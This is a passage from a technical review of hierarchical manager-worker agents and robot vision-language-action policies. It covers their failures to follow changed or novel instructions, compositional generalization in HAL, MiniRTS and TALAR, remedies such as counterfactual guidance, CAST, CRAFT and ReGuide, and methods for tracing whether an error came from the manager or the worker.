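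All four policies usually went for the object in the original instruction. On a real robot, $\pi_{0.5}$ completed the task with the newly requested object in 5.8% of trials and with the original one in 74.2%. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 3.3% and 90.8%.

Fang and colleagues built a larger benchmark, LIBERO-CF, on the same principle. Its 50 tasks use familiar LIBERO scenes with new instructions that involve different objects, objects that used to be background, longer sequences, or objects that the policy never saw in fine-tuning (the later stage of training on the benchmark's own demonstrations). A policy gets credit for grounding if the gripper touches the requested object, even if the object is then dropped. They also recorded how often the policy did the old task instead.

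The table shows the simulation results, in percent. The LIBERO-CF figures are averages over its four task groups. The two studies define an attempt slightly differently, and a gripper can touch both objects in one trial, so the columns may not add up to 100.

| Test | Policy | Went for the requested object | Went for the original object | Completed the requested task | Completed the original task |
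|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang, Cao and colleagues | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 13.0 | 86.5 | 11.5 | 69.5 |
| | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 | 96.5 | 0.5 | 90.9 |
| | FastWAM | 0.5 | 98.3 | 0.0 | 95.0 |
| | LingBot-VA | 1.8 | 96.3 | 1.3 | 84.4 |
| Fang and colleagues: LIBERO-CF | OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 83.6 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| | $\pi_0$ | 28.8 | 63.0 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 30.8 | 65.6 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

These rates depend on the training and the task. *APT* (2026) scored language following separately from physical success. On one pick-and-place suite, $\pi_{0.5}$ followed the language 62% of the time, and the paper's own two-stage policy did so 82% of the time.

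Language did affect the policies' behaviour in these tests. Jiang, Cao and colleagues also replaced the object names with random nouns, and then the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence. In LIBERO's Object tasks, $\pi_{0.5}$ still completed the original task 96.6% of the time with random nouns, but only 64.9% with a random sentence. In the Goal tasks, the rates were 81.5% with random nouns, presumably because the remaining words often identified the task, and 11.7% with a random sentence. But failing when given nonsense doesn't show that a policy will follow a sensible request.

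Fang and colleagues found further evidence that the familiar object was drawing the policies away from the requested one. When they removed the familiar object and kept the new instructions, average grounding rose from 39.0% to 64.4% and success rose from 20% to 40%. Having fewer objects to choose from may explain some of this, but the policies could clearly do more than they did when the familiar object was present.

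### What happens to the word inside the network

Jiang, Cao and colleagues looked for the cause inside the two VLAs. A linear classifier could identify the requested object almost perfectly from the network's representation of the instruction, so the network had not lost the word altogether. But this was an easy test, because the classifier read the same positions where the word had entered the network.

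They then estimated how much each kind of input contributed to the actions, using a measure based on attention, the mechanism by which one part of the network draws on another. In $\pi_{0.5}$, the instruction's share was about 26–28% on LIBERO, but under 2% on another simulated benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0. A small share doesn't prove that the model ignores the instruction, since a single word could decide which object to pick up while the camera images guide every movement of the arm.

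In one trial, the instruction changed from "tomato sauce" to "BBQ sauce", but the attention from the target's name stayed on the tomato sauce, and the robot picked that up. Fine-tuning also changed $\pi_{0.5}$'s representations of instructions, which had been grouped by the requested object but were now grouped mainly by scene in the middle layers. This fits the idea that the policy had learned to associate each scene with one task, but Jiang, Cao and colleagues don't claim to have shown that any of these patterns causes the failure.

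### Amplifying the effect of the instruction

If the instruction shifts the action in the right direction but not far enough, one remedy is to enlarge the shift. Fang and colleagues call their version counterfactual action guidance. It computes one action with the instruction and one without, and then combines them:

$$a_{\text{guided}} = a_{\text{vision}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{language}} - a_{\text{vision}})$$

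With $\omega = 1$, the result is the VLA's ordinary action. Larger values amplify the effect of the words. Suppose the familiar object is on the left and the requested one is on the right. Without words, the policy would move the arm 4 cm left, and with them it moves the arm 2 cm left, so the instruction shifts the movement 2 cm to the right. With $\omega = 3$, that shift triples to 6 cm, and the arm moves 2 cm right. Fang and colleagues used 3 for OpenVLA-OFT and 1.5 for $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$, because too much guidance made the movements less accurate.

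The action without words can come from the same VLA with its instruction removed, which requires no extra training. On LIBERO-CF, this raised $\pi_{0.5}$'s success on the requested task from 13.2% to 16.8%. Using a separate policy trained only on images raised it to 21.7% and reduced completion of the old task from 60.9% to 36.2%. Even with guidance, $\pi_{0.5}$ did the old task more often than the requested one.

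Fang and colleagues also tried a technique common in image generators, deleting the instruction at random during training so that one network could supply actions both with and without it. On the tasks involving former background objects, this network succeeded 3.7% of the time, compared with 24.4% without any guidance. The deletions had given the network more practice at acting without instructions.

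In real-robot experiments, Fang and colleagues gave $\pi_{0.5}$ 20 demonstrations of one task in a scene and at most two of each alternative. One set of tasks used three identical cups, with the middle one as the familiar target. With no demonstrations of picking up the left cup, the robot failed all ten attempts, with or without guidance. With two demonstrations, it succeeded in four of ten attempts without guidance and eight of ten with it. Guidance can only strengthen a response to the words that the policy has already learned.

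### Adding instructions for the same scene

Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, tackled the training data instead. They argue that a policy attends to an instruction only if it adds information about the action that the observation doesn't already supply. Information theory calls this quantity the conditional mutual information, $I(a; l \mid o)$. They derive a lower bound for it using a basic command $c$, such as "turn left", that summarizes the action:

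$$I(a; l \mid o) \geq H(c \mid o) - H(c \mid l, o)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty about the command when only the scene is known, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the instruction is also known. If every recording at a junction shows the robot turning right, both terms are zero and so is the bound. If half show a left turn and half a right turn, and the instruction always specifies the direction, the bound is one bit. The bound therefore grows if each scene comes with several different actions and each instruction clearly selects one.

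CAST adds such alternatives to existing recordings. At a point where the robot could have done something else, a vision-language model proposes a new instruction, such as "turn right at the orange table", and the basic command that would begin to carry it out. A smaller policy, trained to follow basic commands, then produces the movement. CAST therefore generates both the instruction and the movement, whereas HAL's relabeling attaches an instruction to something the worker did.

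Eleven human judges found about 70% of the new instructions correct, and the errors included movements that would probably have ended in a collision. Glossop and colleagues tested a wheeled robot on 27 instructions in hallways, a kitchen and a park, and the added data still roughly doubled its success rate compared with an otherwise identical VLA. The policy trained without the added data did well mainly where avoiding obstacles was enough, as with "move between the rows of chairs".

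Glossop and colleagues' robot-arm experiment isolates the effect of language better. With only the relevant objects on the table, the two policies performed about equally. With distractors added, the policy with the extra training data succeeded twice as often. The other policy often wavered between plausible actions, such as putting an object in the pot or on the cloth.

Glossop and colleagues also tried a hierarchy for navigation, in which a vision-language model acted as manager and chose basic commands for the small policy to carry out. The small policy followed those commands well, because a simple rule had derived its training labels directly from the robot's movements. Yet the pair did badly on all kinds of navigation task. They attribute this partly to the manager, which couldn't predict what a command would lead to until the robot had carried it out.

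### What carries over to workers trained by reinforcement

Most of the workers in these tests learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. The failure rates therefore apply most directly to systems like Ahuja and colleagues', whose worker learned by copying human players, and are weak evidence of how often HAL's worker would fail.

The explanation applies here better than the numbers do, because it concerns what the training requires. If the scene always reveals the task, a worker doesn't need the words to collect the full reward, just as it doesn't need them to copy demonstrations. HAL's random instructions prevent this. *Select-to-Act*, which doesn't reward obedience, lacks this protection.

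Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of training directly in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* They trained one copy of OpenVLA, an earlier VLA, on 16,000 demonstrations and another with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The PPO-trained copy earned a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the correct object and 1 for placing it on the correct receptacle. But the training scenes had only one object and one plate, so this copy could never miss a reward by choosing the wrong object or receptacle.

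At test time, two objects were on the table. The results below show the percentage of trials in which each policy grasped the object and completed the task.

| Objects on the table | Grasped: imitation | Grasped: reinforcement | Completed: imitation | Completed: reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One familiar | 92.2 | 97.4 | 78.1 | 93.8 |
| Two familiar | 79.7 | 82.3 | 61.5 | 75.0 |
| One new | 81.8 | 87.5 | 45.3 | 71.4 |
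| Two new | 65.6 | 75.0 | 29.7 | 57.8 |

A policy that chose at random would make the right first choice about half the time, so both policies probably used the object's name even though training hadn't required it. That ability probably came from the pretrained model. Reinforcement learning improved completion much more than grasping, where the difference was under three points with two familiar objects. This suggests that it helped mostly by improving how the policy handled objects.

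This is also an easier test of instruction following than LIBERO-CF, because Liu and colleagues didn't train a policy on one target in a scene and then ask for another. Each familiar object had been the target in its own training scenes, so training gave the policy no reason to favor one when the two later appeared together.

Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning alone doesn't make language matter more. RIPT-VLA is OpenVLA-OFT further trained with reinforcement learning on task success. In Fei and colleagues' rewording test, it scored 80.1%, while OpenVLA-OFT scored 81.5%.

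CounterAlign makes the reward depend partly on whether the behavior matches the instruction. Kondoh and colleagues paired successful demonstrations with instructions that didn't match them and trained a network to recognize the mismatch. They then used the network's score as part of the reward for offline reinforcement learning, which learns from stored data without new trials. They tested the policy on *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a benchmark where VLAs that succeed over 90% of the time on standard LIBERO mostly fail after small changes to the task. The policy succeeded on 46% of the changed Goal tasks, compared with 17% for $\pi_{0.5}$, and on 26% of the changed Object tasks, compared with 10%. The method also helped when only the objects' positions had changed, so better language following may not account for the whole gain.

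MiniRTS is a harder case because no program can check most of its commands. Xu and colleagues wanted a worker that would win games but still obey a bad order, such as "retreat" when victory is close. They considered training it to win while giving it random commands, but they note that such commands usually hurt its chances, so it tends to learn to ignore them. They instead alternated between two phases. In the first, the worker receives no commands and learns to win through reinforcement learning. In the second, it imitates human players following commands and its own winning games. Thirty volunteers who played with this worker and others voted it the most obedient, and they won more games with it than with the others.

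A trained manager can also remove the need for words, because its instructions will usually be sensible, unlike random commands, and a worker that sees the same map may be able to predict them. If the worker is rewarded only for winning, it then needs the words just for what it can't work out alone, such as which of several equally good plans the manager has chosen.

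## Can workers follow instructions they have never seen?

Five coloured balls and four directions allow 80 instructions such as "put the red ball to the left of the blue ball". A worker that learned each instruction separately would need to practise all 80, but one that learned the colour words, the direction words and how a sentence combines them could practise some and follow the rest. This ability to handle new combinations of familiar words or parts correctly is called compositional generalization.

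The difficulty of a test depends on which instructions the experimenter holds back. A random split might hold back 30% of them. If "red to the left of blue" is in the test, training probably includes "red to the right of blue" and "red to the left of green". A systematic split holds back every instruction with some feature, such as "red" in a certain position, so the worker never practises with the word in that position.

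Many tests are less strict than either. *Inductive Biases for Zero-shot Systematic Generalization in Language-informed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that researchers usually divide BabyAI, a grid world with artificial instructions, by the random seeds that generate its levels. This doesn't keep particular combinations out of training, so the paper filters the seeds by instruction to build a systematic split.

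Understanding new phrasing is different from understanding new combinations of familiar words. *APT* includes a test that changes "tea bag" to "tea pouch" in an instruction to a real robot, which a worker can pass just by recognizing the synonym.

### Four ways to encode a sentence

Before giving HAL a manager, Jiang and colleagues tested whether its worker benefited from receiving instructions as sentences. They started with 600 instructions, which paraphrases and synonyms expanded to more than 10,000, and counted how many the worker completed in an episode of 100 steps. They compared four encodings:

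- A recurrent network reads the words in order.
- A one-hot code gives each instruction its own number, so two instructions about the red ball have nothing in common.
- A bag of words records how often each word occurs and discards the order.
- A lossless code comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses a sentence into a vector and then reconstructs the sentence from it. The reconstruction was perfect, so the vector held all the information in the sentence, but not necessarily as separate words.

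When each of 600 instructions had its own one-hot code, the worker did at least as well as one given sentences. Jiang and colleagues then gave each instruction 4, 10 or 20 interchangeable codes, up to 12,000 in total. Performance fell quickly as the number of codes grew, even though the worker had no new meanings to learn. The worker that read sentences learned faster as the number of instructions grew, presumably because practice with one sentence helps with others that share its words.

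The bag of words learned fastest at first but levelled off at about eight instructions per episode. It can't distinguish "red ball to the left of blue ball" from "blue ball to the left of red ball", because both contain the same words.

With the lossless code, the worker made no meaningful progress in this comparison. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the compositional structure of language is critical for learning. The result does show that having all the information isn't enough if the worker can't easily use it. But the code is an imperfect stand-in for a language without structure. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that it may still be partly compositional. It also worked better when they trained the autoencoder without dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network), and they used that version in the next test.

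### Holding back "red"

Jiang and colleagues then divided the 600 instructions into training and test sets in two ways. One was a random 70/30 split. The other put every instruction with "red" in the first half of the sentence in the test set and the rest in the training set. The table shows the average number of instructions completed per episode.

| Encoding | Random split: training | Random split: new | Systematic split: training | Systematic split: new |
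|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in order | 21.50 | 21.49 | 20.09 | 8.13 |
| Lossless code | 6.26 | 5.78 | 7.54 | 0.76 |
| Random baseline | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

On the random split, the worker that read words did equally well on new and practised instructions. On the systematic split, it kept about 40% of its performance, and the worker with the lossless code kept about 10%.

The lossless-code worker had learned far less to begin with, so comparing 8.13 with 0.76 directly exaggerates the difference in generalization. The percentages are a fairer comparison. This worker kept 92% of its performance on the random split, so poor training alone can't explain its collapse on the systematic split.

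The worker that read words still lost 60%, which is more than it may seem, because the held-back instructions didn't require new arrangements of the balls. One held-back question might be "There is a red sphere; are there any cyan balls behind it?" The training set could include the same relation the other way round, with the cyan sphere first and the red ball in front of it. The same arrangement satisfies both, so the worker had probably practised producing it, but it hadn't practised with "red" in the first part of the sentence.

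The 40% comes from testing one held-back word in one position, so it isn't a general estimate of how well such workers generalize. It also concerns only how the worker reads instructions. It doesn't show that a manager can compose a useful new one, because HAL's manager only picks from a fixed list.

### Sentences that people wrote

Players in MiniRTS could write whatever instructions they liked, whereas a program generated HAL's sentences. The game has seven kinds of unit and six kinds of building on a randomly generated map of 32 by 32 squares, and parts of the map stay hidden until a player's units explore them. Pairs of people won 58.6% of their games against scripted opponents. Two-thirds of their roughly 76,000 instructions were distinct, and some were hard to interpret without context, such as "Send all but 1 peasant to mine" and "If attacked retreat south".

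With so little repetition, a worker can't learn each sentence separately. Hu and colleagues trained four versions of the worker to imitate the players who controlled the units. One received no instructions, and the others received them as one-hot codes, bags of words or recurrent encodings. The one-hot version had to use a single "unknown" code for all rare instructions. Each version then played against the one without instructions, with these results in percent:

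| Worker's encoding of instructions | Won | Lost | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 41.2 | 40.7 | 18.1 |
| One-hot | 49.6 | 37.9 | 12.5 |
| Bag of words | 54.2 | 33.9 | 11.9 |
| Recurrent | 57.9 | 30.5 | 11.7 |

The top row shows the version without instructions playing against itself, so its wins and losses are nearly equal. The recurrent worker's 57.9% isn't comparable with the human pairs' 58.6% because they faced different opponents.

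Word order mattered less here than in HAL. The bag-of-words and recurrent workers predicted the human players' actions almost equally well, and both were clearly better than the one-hot worker. "Attack the dragon with the archer" and "attack the archer with the dragon" contain the same words, but a worker can often tell which one the manager means by seeing which side has the dragon. The scene in HAL gave no such clue, since either ball could go on either side of the other.

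These win rates show that sharing words between instructions helps a worker learn. They don't directly test compositional generalization, because Hu and colleagues didn't hold any combinations of words out of training. The manager also chose from the 500 most frequent instructions, so the worker mostly received sentences it had already practised.

Unlike HAL's experiment, this one also compared ways of encoding the sentences for the manager. All the managers instructed the recurrent worker. When the list grew from 50 to 500 sentences, a manager that read the candidate sentences with a recurrent network improved from 47.8% to 57.9% wins. A manager that used one-hot codes improved to 49.7% with 250 sentences, then fell to 43.1% with 500. The structure of the sentences therefore helped the manager choose among them. Hu and colleagues also trained a manager that could generate sentences word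 by word, but in play they limited it to the same list. It won 54.8% of games with 500 sentences.

### A language made for the task

Ordinary language may also vary in ways a worker doesn't need. A worker has to learn that "Get me a drink" and "Can you take the beverage to me?" mean the same thing. *Natural Language-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Inside-out Task Language Development and Translation* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced TALAR, which learns a code for the task and translates both sentences into it.

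TALAR learns this code from 100,000 examples of a ball moving in HAL's simulated ball world, each paired with a sentence that describes the change. One network takes the scene before and after the move and produces a string of zeros and ones. Some digits identify objects, and others indicate whether a relation holds between them. The designers don't specify the relations. Another network receives this string and the sentence with two pieces blanked out, and has to fill in the blanks. The string therefore has to capture the change as the sentence describes it. A translator then learns to turn sentences into these strings, and the worker learns by reinforcement to follow the translated instructions.

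Pang and colleagues phrased each of 80 instructions in 18 ways and trained the worker on nine of those phrasings. The worker succeeded 99.9% of the time with the phrasings used in training and 78.3% with the other nine. Workers that received the output of BERT, a pretrained language model, through an ordinary trainable layer reached at most 64.2% with the new phrasings. All 80 combinations of balls and directions appeared in training, so the experiment tested new wordings of familiar instructions, and its 78.3% isn't comparable with HAL's 40%.

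The TALAR results also suggest that sentences may not be the best messages for a manager to send. Pang and colleagues trained two managers to instruct the same TALAR worker on an object-arrangement task like HAL's. One produced strings in the task language, and the other, modelled on HAL's manager, chose a sentence by its number in a list. The manager that used the task language learned faster.

The comparison favours the task language in two ways. The worker had learned to follow strings in that language, so the other manager's sentences had to pass through the translator. Also, like HAL's manager, the other manager couldn't make use of the words its sentences had in common, and a manager that could might have done better.

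Pang and colleagues describe their code as compositional too, so the result is also weaker evidence against compositional structure than against English. But the structure they chose added little on new phrasings. Success was 77.1% when they replaced the objects and relations with an unstructured string of binary digits, and 78.1% when they used ordinary continuous vectors. Much of the benefit seems to come from learning to translate separately from learning to act.

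The drawback is that people can no longer easily read the manager's messages. Pang and colleagues found that one digit mostly indicated moves relative to the blue ball and another mostly indicated moves relative to the purple ball, but a third was harder to interpret.

### New pairings on robot arms

Recent tests of vision-language-action models (VLAs) gave much less encouraging results than HAL's. New combinations show that these models tend to act on what they see instead of on the instruction.

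In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) trained SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, to pick up one of five objects on a table. Each object appeared in three of five regions during training and in the other two during testing. The instructions, such as "grasp the" followed by the object's name, were the same in training and testing, so only the pairings of object and region were new.

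*Same Scene, Different Task* (Yang, Na and colleagues, 2026) used four cubes and four plates in matching colours. In the demonstrations, each cube went onto the plate of its own colour. The test instructions were for the 12 other pairings, such as putting the yellow cube on the green plate.

In *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed one part of a familiar LIBERO task at a time, either the object, its destination or the surrounding scene. A quarter of these tests used an object that the robot had never handled in training, so the average result reflects more than the robot's ability to recombine what it had learned.

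The table gives success rates in percent.

| Test | Policy | Familiar combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emukpere and colleagues | SmolVLA | 44.0 | 0.0 |
| Yang and colleagues | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 100.0 | 8.4 |
| | $\pi_0$ | 100.0 | 2.8 |
| | GR00T N1.7 | 98.8 | 1.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 94.0 | 39.0 |
| | GR00T N1.7 | 94.6 | 13.0 |
| | $\pi_0$ | 86.0 | 8.5 |

HAL's worker probably did better because its training covered more combinations. It had practised with "red" in one half of the sentence and with the other colours in both halves. In Yang and colleagues' demonstrations, the plate always had the same colour as the cube. The rule "put the cube on the plate of its own colour" therefore fits those demonstrations as well as the intended rule does. A worker that learns this rule can ignore half the instruction.

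Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning damages the pretrained network's knowledge of the word "green", which it presumably learned before it saw any cubes and which might otherwise lead it to choose the intended rule. When Yang and colleagues used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves most of the pretrained network unchanged, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded on 46.3% of new pairings. But the other two models stayed below 3%, so gentler fine-tuning isn't a general solution.

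More demonstrations may not help either. Emukpere and colleagues also placed the objects at random across the whole table, which removed any link between object and place. SmolVLA then succeeded 2% of the time, and increasing the demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 brought no meaningful improvement. The larger $\pi_{0.5}$ improved with more data, but its success rate remained low.

Training on varied instructions for the same scene seems to matter more. Zhang and colleagues also tested the policy from *APT*, which is designed to strengthen instruction following. Of its 195 successes on changed tasks, 187 came in the one scene where training had included ten different instructions.

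### Can the robot do the task once it finds the object?

A robot can fail a new instruction by going to the wrong object or by handling the right one badly. Zhang and colleagues separate the two in a formula:

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \Pr(\text{reaches the right object}) \times \Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{reaches it})$$

If a robot goes to the right object 40% of the time and completes the task in 95% of those cases, it succeeds 38% of the time overall.

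To test the second factor, they moved the gripper of $\pi_{0.5}$ close to the requested object, into a position like those in its demonstrations, then let the policy continue unaided. Across eight recombined tasks, this raised successful grasps from 64.5% to 95.8%. The policy could usually grasp the object from there but often didn't get into position by itself. Emukpere and colleagues found a similar pattern on their unfamiliar pairings, where SmolVLA grasped some object in 31% of trials but never held the requested one at the end.

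Zhang and colleagues turned this into a system called ReGuide. A separate module locates the object named in the instruction, and ReGuide tracks where the policy is heading. If that is the wrong place, ReGuide moves the gripper to the right one and returns control to the policy. It also corrects some later mistakes. Success on the changed tasks rose from 39.0% to 94.5% when ReGuide received exact positions from the simulator, and to 87.5% when it located the objects from images. On a real robot, success rose from 15% to 90%.

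ReGuide does this by identifying which object the words refer to, which the worker would otherwise have to do. This makes the worker's existing skills more useful but doesn't teach it to read new combinations.

### Training on combinations without demonstrations

CRAFT, Yang and colleagues' method, tries to teach the worker itself. Suppose a demonstration shows the robot holding the yellow cube on its way to the yellow plate. CRAFT keeps the image and changes the instruction to name the green plate. No demonstration shows the correct movement from that arm position. Other demonstrations show the robot placing a cube on the green plate, but CRAFT can't simply copy their movements because the arm starts from a different position.

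CRAFT avoids this problem by having the network produce a skill representation, which uses the image and the words to represent what the robot should be doing now, and a separate state representation, which uses the image alone. Each is a set of vectors. CRAFT combines the skill representation from the changed instruction with the state representation from a demonstration of the green cube going to the green plate, then trains the network to predict the movement in that demonstration. The prediction will be good only if the changed instruction has produced a representation that means "place on the green plate".

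The worker also has to learn when a changed word doesn't matter yet. While the robot is still reaching for the yellow cube, naming a different plate shouldn't affect its movement, so CRAFT trains on those cases too. $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded on 84.2% of the new pairings when trained on both kinds of example, compared with 14.7% when trained only on changes that affected the current step and 0.4% when trained only on changes that didn't.

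The other two models reached 64.3% and 72.1%. When the task included a third step, pressing a coloured button, success on new combinations ranged from 31.9% to 62.6%, compared with about 1% or less after ordinary fine-tuning. With CRAFT, a real robot completed 43 of 60 attempts at new pairings, compared with 9 after ordinary fine-tuning.

Fang and colleagues' counterfactual action guidance, which amplifies the effect of the instruction, reached 66.5% in the same two-step test with $\pi_{0.5}$, but only 6.8% with $\pi_0$ and 4.9% with GR00T N1.7.

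CRAFT requires that the steps always come in the same order and that each step appear in some demonstration. It would not cover a manager that instructed the worker to press the button first.

### Broader experience, and a manager that learns from coaching

The strongest positive evidence comes from a worker with much more varied training. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained a five-billion-parameter VLA on data from many robots, human videos and the web, including failed attempts. The training prompts described the task and how well and how fast the robot had done it.

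The model could sometimes follow instructions that conflicted with its training data. The data showed robots putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, but the model could do the reverse when instructed. It could also move food from the microwave to the fridge, although the data showed only the opposite. For that task, it needed generated pictures of the intended result as well as words.

Ai and colleagues also tested whether variety was responsible. They compared removing the 20% of the robot data with the most diverse tasks to removing a random 20%. Performance on new short tasks was much worse without the diverse data, so the amount of data can't explain the difference.

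Longer tasks needed step-by-step instructions. Simply asking the robot to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer would not have worked, but a person could coach it through loading the fryer with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". Ai and colleagues then trained a manager on the coaching instructions, without new recordings of robot movements. On five tasks, the manager and worker together did about as well as the worker with a live coach. Here a manager did learn to sequence instructions for a task the worker hadn't practised as a whole, although it had a person's example to learn from.

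Success was often above 90% on familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% on new ones. But Ai and colleagues admit that with so much data, it is hard to tell which tasks are truly new. They had collected no robot data for the air-fryer task, for example, but similar appliances appeared in human videos and outside datasets. The colour pairings in Yang and colleagues' test are much less realistic, but the tested combination was certainly absent from the fine-tuning data.

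Language-model agents have seen far more combinations of words than any robot, but they still have trouble when many instructions apply at once. In *SkillFusion* (2026), agents solved programming problems while following four sets of written instructions. As the total number of constraints rose from 20 to 140, their success rate fell from 70.6% to 27.9%. When the SkillFusion system resolved conflicts between the instructions beforehand, the rate fell only from 82.5% to 70.8%, so the agents could then follow most of these large combinations.

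## What happens when the worker misreads an instruction?

A robot arm has to put a screw on a plate. A mushroom and a corn cob lie on the same table. The manager, a vision-language model, issues the instruction "Grasp the screw", and the worker picks up the corn. The manager writes in its reasoning that the gripper is holding the corn and the screw hasn't moved. It issues "Release the corn" and then repeats "Grasp the screw". The worker picks up the corn again, and on the next two attempts it picks up the mushroom.

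*Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (Chen, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports this loop with a manager that could only give short steps of this kind as instructions. The manager had the right plan and noticed every mistake, but it had no other way to ask for the screw.

### Where the error arises

A worker misinterprets an instruction when it acts on a meaning other than the ordinary one. Failures can also have other causes, and each cause needs a different fix.

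| Source of the error | Example | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The manager chose the wrong subgoal | The robot pushes aside objects that aren't in the way while another still covers the target | The same worker succeeds when it receives a better subgoal |
| The words were ambiguous | "Move right", with a carrot and a cube both on the right | The worker succeeds once the instruction specifies which object |
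| The worker didn't know a word | "Grasp the screw", when no label in the robot data mentions a screw | The worker picks up the screw when the instruction gives its position instead of its name |
| The worker understood but couldn't act | The gripper reaches the right object and closes beside it | The robot goes to the right place and fails there, however the manager words the instruction |

*CLARO* (2026) describes a robot that picks objects out of clutter. A manual review of 100 episodes traced ten failures to the manager's reasoning. In five, the manager never identified the target. In three, it identified the target but wasted its moves on a poor strategy, and in two it kept repeating actions that weren't working.

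A word can be only partly unfamiliar to a worker. Even without a manager, a worker sometimes picked up the screw, probably because the word had appeared in its model's pretraining data.

A worker can also understand every word and still fail because it misperceives the scene. In *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of language models, one planning and one acting, in grid worlds and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. In one case the worker placed a box one column too far to the right. It pushed right twice instead of right and then up, which made the puzzle unsolvable.

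Li and colleagues had both models report the state of the scene in a fixed format and used a program to compare the reports. In 85.0% of failed runs, the two models' reports contradicted each other at least once. The worker failed to pursue its subgoal in only 31.1% of failed runs, and low ability was a factor in 8.4%. These counts don't prove that the contradictions caused the failures, since a long run gives the reports many chances to contradict each other.

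In a controlled test, Li and colleagues kept the worker, the scene and the subgoal the same and added correct facts about the scene. When the subgoal was impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol handed control back to the manager 94.5% of the time with those facts and 0.4% without them. Adding a report filled with random values instead didn't help. The worker could respond sensibly to the instruction, but it had been wrong about the scene.

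### Replacing one part at a time

Researchers can apply the same logic to the manager. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a system in which the manager gives a frozen worker subgoals in the form of vectors. When states from recorded runs replaced the manager's subgoals, the system succeeded 73.3% of the time on a block-pushing task. The worker could evidently carry out good subgoals, so the manager's own subgoals had caused most of the earlier failures.

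In *Hi Robot*, Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025) replaced the manager with an expert who typed the instructions. The worker then cleared tables, made sandwiches and collected groceries almost flawlessly, and the researchers concluded that failures came more from reasoning than from movement. But the expert typed whatever seemed most likely to work. A person who knows that the worker has trouble with "screw" will avoid the word, so this test can make a worker's vocabulary look better than it is.

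For navigation agents, *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) proposes correcting a single error and checking whether the run then succeeds. If it does, that error counts as a cause, and the earliest such error gets the blame. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, needed no reruns. They reviewed recordings of a simulated household robot and blamed the earliest error from which it never recovered. If the robot drops a cup, picks it up again and then puts it in the wrong place, the placement is the error they blame.

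In one study, the worker succeeded at 80% of single tasks, but the whole system completed only 19 of 100 longer ones. The researchers attributed 21.0% of the 81 failures to planning, 25.9% to driving or parking the robot's base, and 53.1% to handling objects. The last category combines misreading with poor execution, because it includes both locating the target wrongly and gripping it badly.

The drop from 80% to 19% is also limited evidence about the manager, because the longer tasks had between 2 and 15 steps and the risk of failure grows with each step, as it did with SCOPE's fixed list of subgoals. Still, better planning aids and corrections to the robot's position raised success to 47% with the same worker.

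*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) gives a rule for assigning fault in loops like the one with the screw. The manager is at fault if it repeats the same command despite signs of failure, and the worker is at fault if the manager tries sensible alternatives and they fail too. Under this rule, the manager was at fault in the screw example because it issued "Grasp the screw" four times. But it could only issue short steps, and much of the fault therefore lay with the designers' choice of commands.

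### Six styles of command

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to train the worker, which they call a Steerable Policy, on six styles of command:

| Style | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | "Put the carrot in the pot" |
| Subtask | "Reach for the carrot" |
| Atomic motion | "Move left" or "open gripper" |
| Gripper trace | Move the gripper through a list of pixel positions |
| Point | Grasp the object at a given pixel position |
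| Combination | Move left to the carrot at a given pixel position |

The training data came from Bridge, a collection of real robot-arm recordings with about 38,000 task labels. Image models located the objects and the gripper in each recording. Gemini 2.0, a vision-language model, then divided the recordings into 206,000 subtasks and reworded each one in the various styles, which produced nearly 2 million commands for the same set of recorded movements. For every frame in training, the program picked one of the matching commands at random.

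The recordings contain skills that their original labels don't describe. A worker that learns to wipe a table with "the towel on the left" also practices grasping towels and moving left. If it has handled other small objects, it may also be able to grasp a screw that it can't recognize by name, as long as a point command shows it which object to grasp.

Chen and colleagues tested how much the worker could do by following commands from a person acting as manager. The person had to wait at least two seconds between commands, so they couldn't simply steer the arm. With every style of command available, the person completed nearly all the tasks. Traces and points worked best for unfamiliar objects, and motions worked best for instructions about left and right. Task and subtask commands weren't the best style in any group of tasks, but they were dependable for familiar steps.

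Motion commands worked well partly because the worker didn't take them literally. When its gripper was empty and it was told to move left, it tended to move left and down towards something it could pick up. This helps if there is only one such object, but with two, the command becomes ambiguous.

### What the extra commands gained

Chen and colleagues then tested two managers in place of the person. One was a vision-language model that they trained to write a short rationale and then a command. With this manager, a worker based on OpenVLA succeeded 84.6% of the time, compared with 50.5% for ordinary OpenVLA without a manager. For $\pi_{0.5}$, the figures were 83.7% and 61.3%. On "put the screw in the bowl", success rose from 33.3% to 83.3% with OpenVLA and from 16.7% to 83.3% with $\pi_{0.5}$.

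The other manager was Gemini 3.0, which had no robot training but was given its earlier commands and what happened after each. The table shows the average percentage of each task's steps that the robot completed. "Several styles" means all of them except gripper traces, which Gemini wrote poorly.

| Task | No manager | Subtasks only | Several styles, no reasoning | Several styles, with reasoning |
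|---|---|---|---|---|
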